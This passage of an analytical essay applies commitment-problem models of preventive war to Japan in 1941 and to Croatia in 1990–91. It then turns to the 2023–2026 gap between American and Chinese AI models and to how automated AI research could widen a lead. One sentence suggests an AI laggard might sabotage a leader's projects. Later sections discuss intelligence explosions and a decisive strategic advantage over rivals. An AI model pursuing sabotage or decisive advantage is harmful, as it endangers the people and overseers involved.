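The second of those conditions is much more doubtful than the first. Nagano said in September that Japan faced ruin whether it fought or submitted, and that it should therefore fight. But defeat would mean losing much more than the empire Japan would give up by submitting. Yamamoto had predicted that Tokyo would be burned to the ground three times over. If the other leaders had thought defeat much worse than a retreat from China, their poor odds would have been a reason to give in, however fast those odds were worsening.

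### Misjudgement and politics in Tokyo

Some historians explain the war by what Japanese leaders got wrong. The leaders misjudged American resolve. Many officers thought of the United States as a rich, divided country of immigrants that would lose heart after a heavy first blow. This belief made a bad gamble look better than it was, so it partly explains their willingness to fight, but not their hurry. They judged the trend correctly. In 1941 Japan built 3,200 combat aircraft and the United States built 1,400. In 1944 Japan built 8,300 and the United States built 37,500.

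The Japanese also assumed that the United States would fight for British and Dutch colonies. Roosevelt doubted that he could persuade Congress to go to war for them. In August 1941 the House of Representatives extended conscription by a single vote. Record argues that Japan might have taken the oil of the Indies without war with the United States if it had left Hawaii and the Philippines alone. Japanese planners rejected this because American forces in the Philippines would have been beside their supply route. Japan would have had to trust the Americans not to attack the route from a position that was getting stronger every month, so a commitment problem contributed to this error too.

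American officials also underestimated Japan's readiness to fight, so they saw little need to offer it better terms. Dean Acheson, who helped block the oil, believed that no rational Japanese leader could expect anything but disaster from attacking the United States. Fearon's other explanation for war, private information, fits this mistake well.

Domestic politics affected what Japan was willing to accept. Six of the eight main participants in the conferences that decided on war were serving officers. The army treated a war with the United States as the navy's business and never properly studied it. The navy did not say outright that it would lose. On 12 October, according to records published by JACAR, a Japanese historical archive, the foreign minister told Prime Minister Konoe and three other ministers that there was still room for an agreement with the Americans. Konoe resigned that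 month, and General Tojo, the war minister, succeeded him. Tojo and the army refused to withdraw troops from China, which ruled out most of the deals that might otherwise have been possible.

The army and navy had also chosen to risk this war before the embargo. On 2 July a conference with the Emperor approved the move into southern Indochina and declared that the possibility of war with Britain and the United States would not deter Japan. American sanctions were already hurting Japan, but the commitment problem cannot explain why it was fighting in China or had allied with Hitler.

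Japan's last negotiating terms raise a further difficulty, because its leaders had little reason to ask for an American promise of oil if they could trust no American promise. In November they offered to advance no further than Indochina if the United States stayed out of the war in China, restored trade, promised to supply oil and helped Japan get access to the resources of the Dutch East Indies. Sugiyama said that Japan would call off the attack if diplomacy succeeded by midnight on 30 November. Japan may have asked for access to the Indies because it would have provided a second source of oil, but its leaders evidently thought some agreement was worth having. Washington refused even a temporary return to the position before July, although its army and navy chiefs favoured one as a way of gaining time.

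The commitment account therefore explains the date of the attack better than it explains the war. Once the oil stopped, Japan grew weaker every month, and its leaders had good reason to expect new demands after any concession. But the army's refusal to leave China and the American belief that Japan would back down left Japan to choose between submission and war. If either government had been more flexible, the same shift in power might not have led to war.

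### Fearon's model of ethnic war

In the early 1990s Fearon applied the same reasoning to countries that were breaking apart. *Containing Fear* (Lake and Rothchild, 1996) gives the best short account. It describes peaceful relations between ethnic groups as resting on a kind of contract, with safeguards such as vetoes, power-sharing or a mixed police force. If one group grows stronger, the other's safeguards may no longer be enough.

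The danger is greatest when an old state collapses and a majority is about to take over a new one. The sequence of moves is short:

1. The minority decides whether to accept the new state or fight to leave it.
2. If the minority accepts, the majority gains control of the police, the courts and an army, and then decides how to treat the minority.
3. The minority puts up with this treatment or fights, but it now faces an organised state and has a smaller chance of winning.

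The minority is in the same position as the laggard that fell from 0.3 to 0.1 in the small model. By the third step it would gain nothing from a war, so the majority has no reason to leave it anything at the second step. The minority foresees this and fights at the first step, when war is worth 0.2 to it, although both groups would prefer permanent autonomy worth 0.25.

This can happen even if the majority doesn't hate the minority, because the majority only has to want more for itself and be able to take it. In *Fighting rather than Bargaining*, Fearon later grouped his explanation of ethnic wars with Acemoglu and Robinson's account of coups and revolutions.

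An outside power can solve the problem if the minority trusts it. In the example, suppose a guarantor will enforce the autonomy with probability g, and otherwise the minority is left with nothing. Accepting the new state is then worth 0.25g, which is at least as good as war only if g is 0.8 or more. Lake and Rothchild warn that an intervention both sides expect to fade soon may be worse than none. Even a sincere guarantor may not be trusted enough, because it has to look reliable for as long as the minority remains weak.

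### Croatia, 1990–1991

Serbs were about an eighth of Croatia's population but the largest ethnic group in Yugoslavia. While Croatia belonged to Yugoslavia, its Serbs had a federal army and millions of other Serbs in the same country. Lake and Rothchild note that Croatia had also kept an ethnic balance in its military or police, so that neither group could overwhelm the other. Independence would make Croatia's Serbs a small minority in a state whose armed forces answered to a Croatian government.

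In 1990 Franjo Tudjman's nationalist party won a majority in Croatia. *Understanding Civil War* (2016) describes what followed in the Krajina, a region where Serbs had long lived. In August the Krajina Serbs began a campaign for autonomy, arguing that if Croatia could leave Yugoslavia, they could leave Croatia. Local militias set up roadblocks to keep Croatian officials from interfering with a referendum. In March 1991 the Krajina Serbs declared themselves autonomous, and Serbia recognised them. Croatia declared independence in June, and by the autumn it was at war with the Serb militias and the Yugoslav army.

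This fits the model's first step closely. The Krajina Serbs acted while the Croatian state was still forming and had few heavy weapons. With the Yugoslav army on their side, they were not the weaker party in 1991, and together they took more than a quarter of the country. But they were the declining side, because Croatia could build an army and the Serbs could not be sure how long Belgrade would support them.

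Croatia did build an army, and in August 1995 it retook the Krajina within days. Most of the Serbs there fled, and United Nations peacekeepers in the region did not prevent it. The shift in power that the Serbs had reason to fear was therefore real. But Croatia might have treated them less harshly if they had accepted the new state in 1990, because by 1995 the two sides had fought a war in which Serb forces had driven many Croats from their homes.

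### Belgrade's part

Many accounts of the war blame Serbia's president, Slobodan Milošević, more than any fear among the Serbs of Croatia. He said that if Yugoslavia broke up, its internal borders would have to change to keep all Serbs in one state. He also controlled the Serbian media, which presented a one-sided picture of Croat violence.

A model by Barry Weingast, which Lake and Rothchild discuss alongside Fearon's, shows how such a campaign could work. The model requires only uncertainty about the other group's intentions, not a shift in power. If being massacred would be fifty times as bad as fighting, a group will fight even when it thinks the chance of a massacre is just over 2 per cent, so a leader can start a war by slightly raising the group's estimate of that chance.

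Propaganda alone might not have convinced people. The critical point in de Figueiredo and Weingast's *The Rationality of Fear* is that Croatian actions seemed to confirm what Milošević said. Suppose a Serb citizen thought there was a 5 per cent chance that the Croatian government was planning violence, and then saw a police operation that was four times as likely if the government was planning violence as if it was not. The citizen's estimate should rise to about 17 per cent. If the citizen had known that Milošević had provoked the operation, it would have been weak evidence of Croatian intentions, and the estimate would hardly have changed. But ordinary Serbs could not tell who was causing the tension.

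Some of what Serbs feared in 1991 was exaggerated, and some leaders had an interest in exaggerating it. This considerably weakens the pure commitment account, in which both sides know everything and the minority correctly foresees how the majority will behave. Lake and Rothchild reply that such leaders are as much a product of ethnic fears as a cause of them, and that extremists exist nearly everywhere but succeed only where groups already have reason to feel insecure. Even a citizen who saw through the propaganda could not have known how an independent Croatia would behave ten years later.

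Belgrade's military support is harder to dismiss. It gave the Krajina Serbs most of their power to fight, and without it they might have had to accept whatever Zagreb offered. In the model, that support is one reason their chances were better in 1991 than they would be later. But if Milošević mainly wanted territory, even a perfectly reliable Croatian promise might not have kept the peace, because he would still have had a reason to push the Krajina Serbs towards war. The commitment problem explains why Croatian assurances were worth little to the Serbs, but it cannot show that better assurances would have prevented the war.

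### When a weaker side can act

Distrust of the stronger side's promises was not enough to cause a war in either case. Many of Croatia's Serbs lived in Zagreb and other cities. They faced the same new government as the Serbs of the Krajina and had no better guarantee that it would keep its promises. But they had no territory they could hold and no army nearby to help them, and they did not rebel.

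A declining laggard therefore needs some present ability to hurt the stronger side, but it need not be able to win outright. Nagano expected only to make the war painful for the United States, and the Krajina Serbs wanted to hold their own region, not to conquer Croatia. The important factor is how much the laggard can damage or seize before the stronger side uses its full strength. A laggard in AI might try to do such damage by sabotaging the leader's projects.

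The laggard also needs a reason not to wait. If it expected to be just as able to strike in five years, it would lose nothing by negotiating first. Japan's planners could work out how long they could wait, because they had figures for oil stocks, ships under construction and the weather. The Krajina Serbs had no such figures, but they could see a new state being organised around them.

Precautions by the stronger side can lead the weaker side to attack sooner. From the spring of 1940 the United States kept its main fleet at Pearl Harbor to deter Japan, but Yamamoto observed that a fleet close enough to strike Japan was also one that Japan could reach. In 1941 the United States began sending long-range bombers to the Philippines. Sugiyama used this build-up as one of his arguments for attacking by December, when only a few dozen of the bombers had arrived.

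## The gap between American and Chinese AI models, 2023–2026

The United States leads in AI because American companies make the most capable models. If Chinese companies are catching up, the United States is also the declining side, in something like the position it held in 1946. If they are falling further behind, China has more reason to think as Japan did in 1941.

The American lead has shrunk since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Chow (2026) reports in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that some experts at the time thought American technology was at least three years ahead. In July 2026 the lead seemed, for the first time, to be a matter of weeks, but estimates from other tests that spring and summer ranged from four to eight months. The estimates differ mostly because people measure different things.

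### Differences in test scores

Researchers compare models on *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of scored tasks. The simplest measure of the gap is the difference between the best American and Chinese scores. Stanford's 2026 AI Index put it at only 2.7 per cent, as Caixin Global (2026) reported in April.

Models with similar scores can differ greatly in ability. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated. The table compares some of DeepSeek V4 Pro's scores with those of OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

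| Benchmark | Task | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Competition mathematics | 100% | 97% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Advanced science questions | 96% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Repairing real software | 81% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 46% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71% | 32% |

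GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro have almost the same scores in mathematics but very different scores in hacking, partly because no score can exceed 100 per cent. CAISI estimated each model's overall ability from all its results and found GPT-5.5 ahead by 460 points, on a scale where every 200 points triple the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5's odds of success on any given task should therefore be about twelve times as high. If DeepSeek's model solves an easy task 97 per cent of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it more than 99 per cent of the time, a gap of less than three points. If DeepSeek's model solves a harder task half the time, the same difference in ability means GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 per cent of the time, a gap of about 43 points.

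Another reason is that developers can train their models for public tests, intentionally or not. PortBench and this version of ARC-AGI-2 are not public, and DeepSeek's model did badly on both. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, the model was about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI, which fixed its list of tests before seeing the results, found it about as good as GPT-5, which was eight months old.

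### Counting in months

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index that adjusts for the difficulty of each. Since 2023, Chinese models have taken an average of seven months to match the scores of American models on this index, with a minimum of four months and a maximum of 14. The scores used in this comparison run only to December 2025.

A small gap in those scores can mean a long delay. Late in 2025 Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored about 154 on the index and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max about 145, which is less than 6 per cent lower. By Epoch AI's count, the best score had been rising by only 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a gap of almost nine points takes seven and a half months to close. At 50 points a year, it would take about two months. The percentage means little because the scale has no natural zero. Adding 100 to every score would cut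 the gap from 6 to 3 per cent but leave the delay unchanged.

The gap in months can be measured backward, as the time since the leader passed the laggard's current level, or forward, as the time the laggard will take to reach the leader's current level. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 estimated both for Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot announced on 16 July 2026.

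Estimates of how far Kimi K3 lagged behind American models depended on the index. It was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Intelligence Index, a popular ranking that gave more than half its weight to short coding problems and multi-step computer tasks. On Epoch AI's index, it was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind, based on preliminary results. It was much weaker at hard mathematics than at coding, and on one difficult mathematics benchmark it still trailed an American model that was seven months old.

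The projected gap was longer. Anthropic had launched a much stronger model, Mythos Preview, in April. If Moonshot kept improving at its usual rate, it would reach that level around 23 December 2026, more than eight months after Anthropic. The trend for Chinese models as a whole pointed to March 2027, a delay of 11 months. These dates depend on an estimated score for Mythos Preview, because scaling01 had to convert the score from Anthropic's own version of the index.

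Mythos Preview did not change the backward-looking figure. That figure depends on when American models passed Kimi K3's level, and a new model far above that level cannot change the date. A sudden jump by the leader will widen the backward-looking gap only later, as the laggard takes longer than usual to follow.

Even a correct count of months does not show how much more the leader's AI can do. According to scaling01, the length of the software tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate has been doubling about every four months. At that rate, a leader with a *time lead* of eight months can handle tasks four times as long as the laggard can. If the doubling time fell to two months, the same lead would make the leader's tasks sixteen times as long. This multiple, the *capability ratio*, can grow while the time lead stays fixed. It is probably closer to what matters in a conflict, although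 no benchmark measures what either side could take by force.

### Models that companies have not released

Outsiders can test only the models a company lets them use, and the company may already have a better one. Anthropic's employees had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its launch.

Comparing release dates can understate the gap, as a forum comment, *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, illustrates. Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 in April 2026, and it scored slightly higher on the Intelligence Index than Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. That suggests a gap of less than two months. But Anthropic was already using Mythos Preview in February, while Moonshot had probably finished Kimi K2.6 only a couple of weeks before releasing it. Allowing for this, the commenter estimated the true gap at about six months.

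The reasoning is sound, but the number is a guess, because nobody outside Moonshot knows what it had in its laboratory. In July, scaling01 suspected that American companies were holding back finished models because the law on releasing them was unclear, and thought that their longer safety tests might add another month to the gap. Neither suspicion can be checked from public scores. Unreleased models still matter, because a company's researchers can work with its best model long before anyone else can.

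### The measurements of 2026

Bloomberg Intelligence publishes the best-known estimates of the performance gap. They averaged 10 to 15 per cent over the year before June 2026, and were 9 per cent in May and 6 per cent in June, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By early October, after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September, the estimate was about 3 per cent. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported that figure and also reported that Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University thought the gap had fallen from two or three years to two or three months.

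Rankings from the same summer show how quickly American companies could respond. *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), a 15 September Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reported that Kimi K3 had fallen from third in the world in July to ninth, behind new models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University called the gap "narrow and fragile".

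On 27 October Artificial Analysis (2026) published a new version of its Intelligence Index, in which tests with private questions or answers count for 60 per cent of the score. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 57. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 46. (An *open-weight* model is one whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers that make it up, so that anyone can run it. Moonshot had promised to publish Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights but had not yet done so.) The best open-weight model was 12 points behind the leader, compared with 3 points on the previous version of the index.

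Chinese models' scores fell that week because the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index changed, not because the models got worse. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had scored 60 on an older version in August, according to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (max)*. 杨 (2026) reports in *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* that it scored 32 on the new one, level with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. American models' scores fell too, but by less. The most likely explanation is that the older tests had understated the gap for some time, partly because their questions were public and partly because they gave less weight to long practical tasks. Private tests do not always favour American models. On one of the new ones, which measures whether the maintainers of a software project would accept a model's changes, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 28 per cent and Google's Gemini 4 Argon 25.7 per cent.

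In hacking, private tests did show Chinese models catching up. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched American models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the best open-weight models had been six to ten months behind. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the institute cautions that its result can't be used to predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jumps in hacking ability made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which were among the largest it had ever seen.

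*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports joint tests by the British and American institutes, in which Kimi K3 trailed the best American models. On 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser, the strongest American models took full control of the target 20 times on average, and Kimi K3 never did. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world for general ability that month.

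### How a follower catches up

A follower has several ways of learning from a leader, and most of them cost less than making the original discovery.

The cheapest way for a follower to catch up is to read what the leader publishes. Even an announcement that a method works, without details, saves the follower from paying for the experiments that failed. Relying on the leader's results favours improving existing methods over inventing new ones. Tang Jie, a computer scientist at Tsinghua, told China Daily that China needed more breakthroughs of its own and fewer refinements of existing approaches.

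Open-weight models pass on more than a paper can, since other companies can examine them and train them further. OpenAI released one in August 2025, but the strongest in 2026 were Chinese. Open-weight models therefore now spread advances more among Chinese companies than between the United States and China, which may help explain why China has so many competitors. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts dozens of Chinese companies with competitive models, including the phone maker Xiaomi and the food-delivery company Meituan, so if one fails, another can take its place.

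The most disputed method is *distillation*, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one:

1. The developer sends the stronger model a very large number of questions and tasks.
2. It collects the answers and discards the poor ones.
3. It trains its own model to produce similar answers.

In a milder form of distillation, the stronger model only grades the weaker one's work. Anthropic has accused Moonshot and other Chinese companies of distillation on an industrial scale, allegedly using millions of exchanges with American models, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026).

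It is hard to say how much distillation helped Chinese companies. scaling01 found that their scores on the Intelligence Index had improved faster than those of American companies since about August to October 2025, despite their having less computing power. Distillation would explain that, but so would training aimed at the index's tests, or the fact that following is easier than leading. The analyst also looked at only the two fastest-growing Chinese companies. Better evidence came in November 2026, after American companies had become more effective at blocking distillation. Z.ai missed the planned release date of its next large model, GLM-5.5, and the new safeguards were part of the reason, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This suggests that Z.ai had depended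 on distillation to some extent.

Hiring and theft can transfer what the other methods do not. An engineer who changes employers takes along knowledge that nobody has written down, such as which experiments failed and why. Someone who stole a model's weights would have the whole model, even if its owner had never released it. The public accusations against Chinese companies mostly concern distillation and smuggled chips, neither of which provides a finished American model.

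Except for hiring and theft, these channels give the follower only what the leader has chosen to publish or sell. They can quickly cut a three-year lead to several months, but they help less as the follower gets closer, because there is less left to copy. The rapid catch-up of 2023 to 2025 is therefore weak evidence that the remaining gap will close the same way.

### What preserves a lead

Companies need computing power to run preliminary experiments, train large models, and serve them to users. A company with more chips can also run more copies of a model at once, so two countries with equally good models may still be able to do very different amounts of work with them. Investment pays for chips and staff, and the 2026 AI Index put American private investment in AI at $285.9 billion, well ahead of China's. China has also built a great deal of computing capacity, but Yu Xiaohui, a former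 head of a Chinese government research academy, told China Daily that Chinese chips often use different software systems, which slows developers down.

Chinese companies had partly made up for this by renting American chips in other countries, until a US rule began requiring licences for large amounts of such computing power on 19 November 2026. Moonshot usually makes a major release every six months. People familiar with its plans told The Business Times that it expects the interval to grow to 12 months or longer if it loses all its overseas computing power.

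Releasing a major model once a year instead of every six months would increase Moonshot's average lag from about eight months to about 11. This rough estimate assumes that each release matches the best American model of five months earlier, which is about where Kimi K3 stood on Epoch AI's index. Moonshot's lag would then grow from five months at each release to 11 months just before the next one on a six-month schedule, or 17 months on a yearly one. China's overall lag would grow less if other Chinese companies released strong models in between. But those companies also rent chips abroad, and GLM-5.5 may now not appear until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

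The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* presents the loss of chips and of distillation as a sudden threat to the whole Chinese industry, but there are signs that the industry can adapt. Meituan trained its LongCat 2.0 model, released in June 2026, entirely on Chinese chips. On 23 November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which it says performs as well as models three or four times its size. If that is right, Chinese companies may need fewer chips than before, though American companies could make their models similarly efficient and would still have more chips.

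### Which way the gap is moving

The measurements differ in what they test, so only figures that use the same method at two dates say much about direction.

| Measure | Earlier | Later | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance gap, Bloomberg Intelligence | 10–15% (average for the year before June 2026) | About 3% (October 2026) | Narrower |
| Hacking, open-weight models, UK AISI | 6–10 months (most of 2025) | 4–7 months (mid-2026) | Narrower |
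| General ability, open-weight models, Epoch AI | Epoch AI: 3 months (2025) | Epoch AI: 4 months (since January 2026) | Slightly wider |
| World rank of Kimi K3, ABC News | Third (July 2026) | Ninth (September 2026) | Wider |

The last row follows a single model, and any model falls in the rankings as it ages. The first row may have the same weakness as the older Intelligence Index if it relies on similar public tests. The two middle rows are the most careful comparisons, but they fall on opposite sides of Epoch AI's long-run average of seven months. CAISI estimated eight months in April 2026, and scaling01 estimated four to five in July.

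The record therefore suggests that the American lead shrank greatly until about 2025, and has since been several months, growing and shrinking without a clear trend. Evidence from late 2026 suggests it may be widening again, but that could reverse within months, as it has before.

The American lead is neither clearly shrinking nor clearly growing, and each government could conclude that it is losing ground. An American official who follows Bloomberg's figures would see a lead that had almost vanished in a year, while a Chinese official who reads about delayed models and blocked chips would see the United States pulling away. In the small model, both sides know the numbers, so only one can expect to decline. In practice, both might expect to decline, which would give both a reason to act early.

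Extrapolating the trend does not help much, because the result depends on the index used. An extrapolation by scaling01 from the Intelligence Index had Chinese models overtaking American ones in late 2027. The same method applied to Epoch AI's index implied that they never would.

Both forecasts also assume that progress will work as it did between 2023 and 2026, when people did most of the research and a follower could learn from whatever the leader released. If AI comes to do most AI research, a company's speed will depend more on how good its best internal model is and how many copies it can run. A leader could then spend months using an unreleased model to build the next one, while a follower would have nothing to copy. So far, a six-month lead has meant that Chinese companies reach each level six months later, but nobody has observed what a leader can do with six months of research done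 by AI.

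## How automated AI research could widen a lead

A company that has the best AI can use it to develop the next one. In *recursive self-improvement*, this process repeats, with AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research faster. This could make a lead compound, because the leader would have better AI for research as well as a better product. The process could also slow down if the difficulty of finding improvements grows faster than AI's ability to find them.

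### From Good's machine to the AI laboratory

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could build one better than itself. He called the result an intelligence explosion. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) describes AI in this scenario as improving itself faster the smarter it gets, and becoming godlike almost immediately after passing some threshold.

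In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that the effect of an intelligence explosion on rivals depends on how long it lasts compared with the gap between the leading projects. If it takes days and the second project is months behind, the first project finishes before the second begins, but if it takes decades, several projects go through it together. The first to finish might gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, a position strong enough to impose its will on all rivals and keep doing so.

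Recent work mostly describes a more gradual process inside AI companies:

1. AI agents write code, run experiments and suggest ideas, so the company can try more ideas in a month.
2. Some of the ideas work and make training more efficient.
3. The company trains a better model on the same chips.
4. The better model takes over more of the research, and the cycle starts again.

This is the software loop. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* adds two slower loops, one in which AI designs better chips and one in which AI and robots build more of them. New software can run on existing chips within days, without waiting for factories to make new ones, so arguments that a lead could widen suddenly rest mainly on the software loop.

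### The growth equation

Let x be the leader's capability, for example the amount of research its AI can do in a month. Suppose it grows at the rate

dx/dt = a × x^(1+β),

where a is a constant, and the laggard follows the same curve τ years behind. The number β describes how progress changes as AI improves.

If β is zero, capability grows by the same percentage every year, and the ratio of the leader's capability to the laggard's stays constant. For example, a laggard half a year behind a leader that doubles its capability every six months always has half the leader's capability. If β is negative, percentage growth slows down, and the ratio shrinks towards 1 even though the laggard is still τ years behind.

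If β is positive, percentage growth keeps speeding up, and the idealised curve runs to infinity at some date T. The ratio is then

((T − t + τ)/(T − t))^(1/β),

which grows without limit as t approaches T. The table uses β = 1 and a laggard half a year behind. It assumes that each side's power is proportional to its capability, so that the laggard's share of the total is 1 divided by 1 plus the ratio.

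| Time before T | Capability ratio | Laggard's share of power |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1.1 | 0.48 |
| 2 years | 1.25 | 0.44 |
| 1 year | 1.5 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 years | 6 | 0.14 |

The time lead is six months in every row, but the laggard's share of power falls by more than two thirds.

In the small model, a declining side fights if p − δp′ exceeds a threshold, which was 0.11 with the numbers used. Suppose one period is roughly a year. Between two years and one year before T, the laggard falls from 0.44 to 0.40, so p − δp′ is 0.08, which is below the threshold, and the laggard keeps the peace. Over the final year it falls from 0.40 to 0.14, so p − δp′ is 0.27, which is above the threshold, and the deal breaks. The laggard would therefore accept a slightly worse position for years and then have a strong reason to attack.

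The equation is only an illustration, since real progress would slow at some physical limit well before T. Doubling a state's AI capability may not double its power either, particularly when both it and its rival have nuclear weapons.

The assumption that both sides follow the same curve leaves out differences in resources. If the leader has more chips, its constant a is larger, and its lead can widen without any feedback, much as the American fleet outgrew the Japanese one. With β = 0, the ratio of their capabilities grows as long as the difference in chips lasts. With β = −1, it settles near the ratio of the two constants, so a leader that progresses twice as fast from the same level ends up about twice as capable. A shortage of chips can therefore make a laggard the declining side even if AI never speeds up its own development.

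### If the laggard can copy

A laggard that learns from the leader does not have to make every advance itself. Suppose the leader's capability is x, the laggard's is y, and copying adds m × (x − y) a year to the laggard's own progress. If the leader's capability stayed constant, copying alone would close 63 per cent of the gap in a year with m = 1, and 86 per cent with m = 2.

If β is 1, the capability ratio shrinks as long as m is larger than the laggard's own growth rate, a × y, and grows after that. Copying therefore delays when the lead starts to compound. The next table starts one year before T, with a ratio of 1.5, and shows where the two sides stand 0.9 years later.

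| Copying rate m | Capability ratio | Laggard's share | p − δp′ | Result (threshold 0.11) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 0.14 | 0.27 | Fights |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 0.24 | 0.19 | Fights |
| 1 | 2.2 | 0.31 | 0.12 | Fights |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.41 | 0.03 | Keeps the peace |

In the last row, the ratio falls to 1.25 and then climbs back. For about seven months the leader is the declining side, though it loses too little to have a reason to attack. After that, the laggard becomes the declining side.

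The laggard has to copy very fast to keep up with an explosion. To hold the ratio at 1.5 until a tenth of a year before T, it would have to cut its time lag from six months to 18 days. The copying rate m would probably fall if the leader kept its best models to itself, but it could rise if the laggard's own AI helped it work out what the leader had done.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures how fast followers can move by examining models from 2023 to 2025 that reached some level of capability with less computing power than any earlier model. The computing power needed to reach a given level fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. The best-known earlier study, which covered 2012 to 2023 and only the first stage of training, found a factor of about 3. At the newer rates, a laggard with a tenth of the leader's computing power could train an equally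 good model seven to ten months later, compared with about two years at the older rate. This assumes that the laggard obtains the better methods or finds them itself.

### How quickly research runs into diminishing returns

Researchers estimate a quantity closely related to β, called r, which is the number of times software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort put into it doubles. If AI does the research, and research effort grows in proportion to AI's capability, then β = 1 − 1/r. The loop speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1.

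Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson compared past software gains with the growth of the research behind them in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* They concluded that the feedback loop of AI improving AI software is probably strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. The first AI systems able to do all AI research might then create far more advanced ones within months, even with a fixed number of chips. Researchers at Epoch AI also think returns high enough for this are possible, but the evidence is patchy and differs between kinds of software.

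A rough calculation shows why r could be above 1 and why it is hard to estimate. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts many benchmarks on one scale and estimates that the computing power needed for the same result falls about sixfold a year, which is 2.6 doublings in efficiency. The number of researchers in the industry has not grown sixfold a year, so if only people count as research effort, r is well above 1. But researchers also use far more computing power for experiments than they used to. If that counts as effort too, effort has grown faster and r is lower.

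The β = 1 in the tables is also an extreme value, because the equation then requires r to be infinite, which means that ideas never get harder to find. With r = 1.5, β is one third. A leader improving as fast as the first table's leader was a year before T would then be three years from T. Over the next nine tenths of a year, the ratio would rise from 1.6 to 1.9, and the laggard's share would fall from 0.39 to 0.35. That gives 0.08, and the deal survives. In the following period the share would fall to 0.26, and the deal would only just break. If returns are lower but still exceed 1, the danger arrives later and both governments have more time to see it coming.

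Past data may also overstate r because some methods help large training runs much more than small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson 2026) gives an invented example of a method that saves almost nothing in a run of 10^20 operations but makes a run of 10^25 operations four times as efficient. If companies discover such a method while their computing power is growing, part of the apparent gain from research comes from the extra chips, and that part would stop if the number of chips stayed fixed. Davidson expects the effect to be small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, and the size of their training runs changes little in that time. This is a guess about how companies work, and they could settle it by publishing the data.

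### Whether computing power would hold research back

AI can multiply the thinking that goes into research, but testing ideas takes large experiments, which need chips. A thousand AI researchers sharing one computer would spend most of their time waiting. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats this constraint as one of the strongest objections to a software explosion.

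Economists describe the problem with the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is below 1, extra labour adds less and less without extra computing power, and research speed has a ceiling, which disappears if the elasticity is 1 or more. The table uses a standard formula that gives labour and computing power equal weight to show how much faster research would go with a fixed number of chips.

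| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Highest possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | No limit |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between computing power and researchers from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The reasoning is that computing power has become much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, so if companies responded by using far more of it per researcher, they can probably replace one with the other.

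The result depended on how the study defined an experiment. The first version counts only computing power, and in it the two inputs were good substitutes. The second assumes that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, so cheaper chips buy fewer experiments than they seem to. In that version the inputs were poor substitutes, which would put a ceiling on research speed. The study covers only four companies, and outsiders have to guess many of the figures, so it does more to identify the disputed assumption than to settle the dispute.

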